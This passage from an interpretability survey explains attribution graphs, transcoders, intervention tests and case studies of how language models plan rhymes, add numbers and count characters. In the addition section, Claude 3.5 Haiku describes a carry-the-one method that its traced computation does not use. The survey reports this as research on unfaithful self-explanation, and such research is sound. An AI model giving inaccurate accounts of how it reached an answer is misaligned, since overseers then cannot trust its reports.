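where A is now the matrix of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500.

The same quantities measure how much of the computation the features capture. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence. The "Paris" feature would score 0.9. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every node took 10% of its input from errors, a path through three such nodes would keep only 0.9³, or about 73%, of its influence.

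On a representative prompt, the graph from the 18-layer model's largest cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The wide gap in replacement is consistent with the shorter paths in cross-layer graphs, which leave fewer places for errors to enter.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so a person has to label the features and group them into supernodes. For example, features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts might all matter in a prompt only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but it couldn't produce all the groupings they needed. Labelling is also error-prone. Even on addition problems, where they could check a feature on every possible input, they had mislabelled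 a feature for adding digits 6 and 9 as one that represents sums ending in 5.

The grouping also hides a mismatch between the features and the concepts people care about. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which Haiku would say the word.

### Testing a graph by intervention

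A graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion about the original model is a hypothesis until someone tests it there. The researchers suppress or amplify a supernode in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally from there on, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. Adding the feature's vector at every layer could count its effect twice, since its contribution at one layer may help cause its contribution at the next.

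These tests are weaker than they may seem. If a graph shows feature A exciting B, which excites C, then suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the frozen linear path between them is the same in the test as in the graph, so only the effect on C really tests the graph. The researchers also usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little.

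For a more systematic check, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph predicts fairly well which effects will be large.

Predicting the size and direction of a change is harder. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded from layer to layer, and grew much faster for the sizes of the changes than for their directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. A graph from this method is therefore better evidence for a claim such as "this group of features promotes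 that one" than for a numerical prediction about the end of a long chain of steps.

### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph shows some of the steps a model takes on one input. A graph of a model adding 36 and 59, for example, doesn't show how the model adds other numbers. To recover a general procedure, researchers need to find connections between features that hold across inputs.

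Part of each edge already has this property. When a source feature writes to the residual stream and the target reads it directly, without attention in between, the virtual weight is the same for every prompt:

V = (sum of the source's decoder vectors between the two layers) · (the target's encoder vector)

These are called global weights, and together they form a wiring diagram of the transcoder. Most of the diagram is hard to read because of interference. The residual stream holds millions of features, so almost any two overlap slightly and have a nonzero weight between them. If the two are never active together, the connection does nothing, however large its weight. In about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together.

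One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. On two-digit addition, this gave a diagram in which most connections made sense. Another is to weight each connection by how strongly the features are active together. If aᵢ is the source's activation, aⱼ is the target's, and E stands for an average over text, then

TWERA = V × E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ]

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) filters out many of the meaningless connections, but it can also promote tiny weights between features that often occur together. It works badly for inhibition because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero.

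A feature's connections can show what it does when its usual description fails. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Both generally respond to the word "green" and to texts about the colour, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. Ranking their downstream connections by TWERA showed that the first fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

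Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average normalised rank |
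|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but the best score was still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. The differences are uncertain because there were only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary. Still, the low scores for the usual descriptions are a reason for caution about the labels in attribution graphs, which rely heavily on those descriptions.

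### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps?

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's activations without following the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this in the Copenhagen example. The graph from single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. The researchers write that if the model really does this, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

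The main criticism is that the training objective favours such shortcuts. Suppose the model uses feature A to compute B at one layer, then uses B to compute C at the next. A transcoder can represent this as two steps, from A to B and from B to C. But since A can write to both layers, the transcoder can also represent it as two separate one-step effects, from A to B and from A to C, in which case B appears to have no effect on C.

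The shortcut incurs a smaller penalty. If B and C each require a decoder vector of length 1, two active features have a combined length of 2. A single feature that writes both vectors has a length of √2, or about 1.41, because the penalty is based on the length of the two vectors concatenated. Because tanh levels off, the extra vector adds even less to the penalty.

Critics tested this on a toy network whose weights they had set by hand, so that they knew its algorithm. It takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

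(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the parts of the two XORs. A single neuron in the second layer adds these up and is active only if both XORs are true. Removing that neuron breaks the network, so the second step is real.

The critics trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features, all in the first layer, that worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated for the four combinations of inputs that make the whole expression true, and the others activated for cases in which one of the XORs was false. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps.

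The critics found signs of the same thing in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the active features of single-layer transcoders were spread evenly across layers. When Gemma 2 2B recited a well-known software licence, the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph showed general grammatical features working alongside a smaller memorised part.

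They acknowledged limits to this result. Their network was tiny, and a lookup table that works for 16 inputs may be impossible for all the inputs a language model can receive. They had no known algorithm to compare with in GPT-2 or Gemma, so in the licence example the cross-layer graph could be correct, and the extra steps in the other transcoders' graphs could be ones the model doesn't take. They also tested only MLPs, not attention. The experiment shows that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step and gives a good reason to expect this in language models, but nobody knows how often it happens there.

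Later training results fit the same explanation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. For each token, the training method kept 360 features active, chosen from all layers together. Most were in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 had 13.8 active features on average, more than its low error would suggest, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues' explanation is that an early feature can write to many later layers while counting as only one active feature.

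Their method reduced the reconstruction error to 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU transcoder that used more active features. The lower error also made the attribution graphs more complete. However, a complete graph can still contain shortcuts. The toy network's transcoder had no reconstruction error, so its graph would have been complete but wrong about the second step.

### Explaining attention

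Because the attention patterns are frozen, the original attribution graphs also don't show why the model attended to a particular word. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues say that on many prompts this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

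Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with QK attributions, named after queries and keys. Before a head converts its scores into weights, the score between two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking, x_k is the stream at the position it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If a sparse autoencoder breaks each stream down into features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features:

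aᵢaⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here vᵢ and aᵢ are the direction and activation of a feature at the first position, and vⱼ and aⱼ are those of a feature at the second. There are also terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features drew the head's attention. For "Sally", one important pair involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features on the "Sally" side, only in the attention calculation, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

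They also had to find out which heads carry each edge. Between features many layers apart, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But without transcoders, the edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt.

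QK attributions explain the score a head gives each word, but the head's attention to a word also depends on the other words' scores. A head can attend to a word because the other words' scores are suppressed, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

### Open-source tools and tracing through neurons

Several groups have released tools that let researchers outside Anthropic trace circuits. Anthropic published its graph viewer, and a library called circuit-tracer computes graphs for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) supports both training cross-layer transcoders and producing the graphs, and Zhuo and colleagues released the weights of their cross-layer transcoders.

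Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits without a trained dictionary, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Neurons had looked like a poor choice in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations between the MLP's two matrices, σ(W₁h′ + b₁) in the notation of the first section, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced a noisy estimate of each neuron's importance with one that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on a given input, much as Anthropic's method does.

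They tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept the neurons in the circuit, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit to see whether any preference was left. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, which matches what sparse autoencoder features achieve.

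Neuron circuits have no reconstruction errors, because neurons are part of the model itself. But they may be harder to interpret, as Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features scored well above neurons for interpretability. The agreement test measures how few units control a behaviour, so it doesn't show whether each unit has a clear meaning. However, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons with recognisable roles in a task about state capitals, such as mapping a city to its state.

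### Describing graphs automatically

Labelling and grouping nodes by hand limits how many graphs anyone can study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activations across several prompts and tests the groups against random sets of features from the same layers. ADAG, which the researchers behind the neuron circuits published in April 2026, also writes the descriptions.

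*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each input token contributed to each neuron's activation on each prompt, and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely output token. It groups two neurons only if they are similar in both respects, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. A language model then proposes descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's behaviour from each description without seeing the data, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

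One test compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had already picked out by hand, scoring them by the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour. ADAG scored 0.77 to the expert's 0.78 on what activates a group, and 0.81 to 0.65 on the group's effects on the output. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, since it could pick the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the judging.

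ADAG also formed its groups automatically for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, although the researchers chose the number of groups. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut Llama's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised its probability for "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

A harder case was a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. ADAG traced about 150 variants of the prompt and found a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" and steers the model towards safe advice. Switching this group off raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also made more of the answers incoherent. Another group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint and steers the model towards harmful advice. Doubling its activations raised the rate of harmful answers to 90%.

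## What have attribution graphs shown about how models combine concepts?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It found evidence that the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. It also found evidence that the model memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

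### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In their graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" excite a group that the researchers named "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name some capital city. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both excite a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. The graph also has direct connections from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" group, which skip Texas and look like a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

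The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model by pushing its features to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to represent the state and the kind of answer separately, and to combine them late.

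To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a set of California features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap shows that later layers can use a representation of a state to produce the name of its capital, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not do. It doesn't show how much of the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the memorised link. The graph also doesn't explain how the model recalls that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it shows that step only as a connection between two groups of features.

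The intermediate step also appears in questions other than the Dallas one. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features in each graph into groups based on their descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in the graphs for 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. This is good evidence that the intermediate concept is usually present, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on it.

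Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation when Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word it applies to (from "small" to "hot") or the output language without changing the other two. The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. However, switching to synonyms required six times the features' normal activation. The original graph also didn't show why "small" turned into "large". Kamath and colleagues later traced this step to a limited set of attention heads that respond to features for "opposite". When they suppressed those features in the French prompt, Haiku began to give synonyms of "small" instead.

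### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Because the model produces one token at a time, it could write most of the line before choosing a rhyme for the last word, and the researchers expected it to do so.

The graph for "rabbit" ran through features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in that line by activating features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like".

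When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and switched on features for "green", taken from another poem, the last word became more likely to be "green". The same edit at any other token had no effect. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new ending doesn't rhyme, but the model still built a sensible line around it.

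The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning a word ahead.

Later studies looked for the same mechanism in open models, and some defined it more strictly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future token is active early and influences every token leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can decode the coming rhyme from those where replacing the activations makes the model produce a different rhyme.

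The results differ between models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that in the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, where the model has no rhyme to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't specifically active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. The two models are about the same size, so scale can't fully explain the difference.

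*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested smaller open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. None of the feature directions it tried there changed the rhyme, although the same directions did when applied where the model produced the word. Replacing the activations without using features also had no effect. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The study estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, so the result limits how far the original finding generalises but doesn't contradict it.

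### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check of the features, because there are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all of them and plotted which problems activated each feature. They then traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The graph has two main paths and a third path of intermediate precision. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

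This method doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough sum already includes it. However, the rough sum must be accurate to within about five. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, not 95. A person could also estimate the sum and then correct the last digit, but column addition is more reliable.

Between the inputs and the sum, the graph contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup features. One of these is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, or the other way round. To see why the model needs them, suppose a single feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its preactivation would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

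f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

With the threshold at zero, a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds to 5. The network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs, then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

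The researchers set each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed Haiku's answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 changed the answer to 91, although adding 6 + 6 in the same way would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The effects on the two paths are better evidence. Suppressing the features for either last digit left the rough path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path.

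The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The graph doesn't show how a citation leads the model to add.

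When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same kinds of features as before, with no step for carrying. Haiku correctly said that it combined 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but it left out the rough estimate and described the school method instead. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a different process, so it can describe a correct method that it doesn't use.

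### Does a model add with heuristics or trigonometry?

The rough path and the last-digit path resemble an earlier account of arithmetic in open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers.

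When Llama is given "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron boosts the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but the boosts add up. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs were enough for the model to do the arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to at least one simple pattern.

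They then removed all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each problem fits several patterns. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

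Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T defines a circle. On the circle for T = 10, numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. The number 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the point for numbers ending in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the two positions add up to 0.95 of a turn. The circles and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by combining angles, a method called the Clock algorithm, which other researchers first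 proposed for small networks trained on modular addition.

They tested the helix by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing its state for that number with the helix's approximation of the state for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the true state. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore preserves most of the information that GPT-J uses to add.

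In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model gets from the two helices to the third. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

The two accounts agree on much of the mechanism, and they have two models in common, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Both find that a small share of the neurons in the middle and later MLPs performs most of the computation. The same neuron can fit both descriptions. If its input follows a cosine with period T = 10 and exceeds the threshold only near the peak, the neuron will respond to a single last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic. They accept that Fourier features of this kind, which other researchers had found,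 play a part in addition, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

The main disagreement is about how the pieces fit together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, although some of their neurons prepare information for later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered procedure with a well-defined intermediate result, the helix for the sum. Haiku's graph also runs in order, from inputs to lookup features to sums, but its lookup features resemble a memorised table more than a trigonometric identity. A model could store numbers on a helix and still combine them by lookup, and finding the helix doesn't rule this out unless researchers have also isolated the combining step.

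The models' mistakes don't decide the question either. Nikankin and colleagues contrast their models' imperfect accuracy with the reliability of a true algorithm, but an algorithm working with noisy angles would also make errors. Their account does cover more operations than the helix account. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on multiplication by 1.5 and on integer division.

More recent results support the helix representation more strongly than the Clock algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on sums in a Llama model and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from about layer 15, where the model begins to compute the sum. The same probes found similar patterns when the model was working with hours, weekdays and months. But in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch to add numbers that fit in a single token could solve the task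 in several ways, and the representations they learned varied with the training method.

### Counting characters to break a line

The algorithm is described more fully in the line-break case than in the other three. Many texts, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To continue them correctly, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens without being told how many characters they contain.

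In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku decides when to start a new line. In their main example, each line holds 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Including the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. Haiku correctly writes "tin" on the current line but starts a new line before "aluminum".

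An attribution graph showed in outline how a model predicts line breaks. One set of features represents the number of characters so far in the current line, and another represents the width of the previous line. Together they activate features for the space remaining, which combine with features for the likely next word to predict a break.

To see how Haiku represents the character count, the researchers averaged its activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, and the 150 points formed a twisting curve. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Place cells in animals' brains are similar in that each responds to a particular location.

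A straight line would be simpler, but 150 points along it would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct without making the activations huge. It also makes counts easier to compare. In a simplified version with a single circle, let the count i be at angle θᵢ and the line width k at angle θₖ. The dot product of the two unit vectors is

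cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

which is largest when the count equals the width. If an attention head first rotates one of the vectors by a small fixed angle, the peak moves to counts slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break just as the current line is about to run out, whatever the width. With a single number for each quantity, the dot product would be i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak at the end of the line.

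Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that use a rotation to align the model's representations of character count and line width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25. After it, the similarity was close to 1 for counts just below the width, while a random head from the same layer showed almost no structure. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so a single head isn't enough. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets to distinguish all the distances that matter.

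In its late layers, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The character count starts as an estimate. Heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Each head works well over a different range, and heads in the second layer refine the result. So the algorithm is neat at the level of counting, subtracting and comparing, but it gets its count from a set of heuristics.

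When the researchers removed the count's six dimensions, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the count on the last two tokens with a different one changed whether Haiku broke the line. The researchers also used their account of this mechanism to find an input that would cause an error. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly came from code.

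Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They learned from the graph which quantities to look for. But the graph also split the count into many separate features, and the researchers had to notice the curve themselves. They still don't know how Haiku determines a single line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

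A model that arranges its counts on a tidy curve doesn't necessarily break lines well. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers trained a model to arrange its counts on an idealised helix. Its line breaks were off by an average of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model trained directly on the task.

### How selection limits the conclusions

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

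The Dallas case therefore shows that Haiku can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so. Every published case could show a clear chain of steps even if half of a model's answers came from thousands of small effects with no simple description, because graphs might be readable only for the other half. The estimate of a quarter doesn't measure the share of clear chains either. Some graphs fail because the transcoder lacks the right features or because the important step is in the attention patterns, and the researchers didn't choose their prompts at random.

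The choice of task adds to the bias. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that are common in the training data and that the model does well, because these are likely to have clearer mechanisms. This makes sense for finding an algorithm, but it makes the results a poor guide to unusual tasks. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for planning in small models in domains other than rhyme, including code and cooking, but only rhyme had features distinct enough for the method. The models may also plan in other domains, in ways that these features don't separate.

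Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to more models and kinds of input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted them to questions about images in Gemma 3, where analyzing one simple question takes 20 minutes on a high-end chip. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text and used a language model to pick out interesting ones for people to review. Reviewing only those would repeat the selection problem. Testing a random sample of the 1,000 with interventions would better show how often a graph reveals a mechanism the model uses.

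## What algorithms have been recovered from small networks trained on arithmetic?

Researchers haven't isolated the step in which a large language model combines two numbers, partly because addition is one of thousands of things the model does. A small network trained only to add is much easier to study because researchers can examine all its weights and run it on every possible input. They have studied modular addition the most.

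### Modular addition and grokking

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In general, the task is to find (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

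The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and others first reported this late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. Some researchers suspected that it happened only in transformers until others found it in simpler networks, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts.

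### Adding angles

A network that had only memorised its training pairs couldn't add new pairs, so this network must have learned a more general method. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds angles, using the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for larger models. The algorithm places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 at equal steps around a circle, so adding b means rotating by b steps. The numbers can also go around the circle k times instead of once, which puts a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency.

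The method has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wₖa and wₖb, for a few values of k.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into products, which give the angle of the sum:

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of c:

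   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc)

4. The network adds the results for all its frequencies:

   score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The third step doesn't need to multiply inputs again, because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. If p is prime, each cosine this step produces reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

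For example, take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

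Every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, which can be shown by extending the sum to run from k = 0 to 6. For a wrong answer, the seven cosines are the horizontal positions of seven points spaced evenly around a circle, so they add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, and the terms for 4, 5 and 6 equal those for 3, 2 and 1, so 1 + 2 × score = 0.

With only k = 1, the right answer would still score highest, but by much less. It scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62, a gap of 0.38 compared with 3.5 when the network uses all three frequencies. The single-frequency gap shrinks as p grows, to only about 0.0015 for p = 113. The other single frequencies give the same gap, but the closest wrong answers are 5 and 6 for k = 2, and 0 and 4 for k = 3. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency therefore scores lower at the others.

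### Finding the method in the weights

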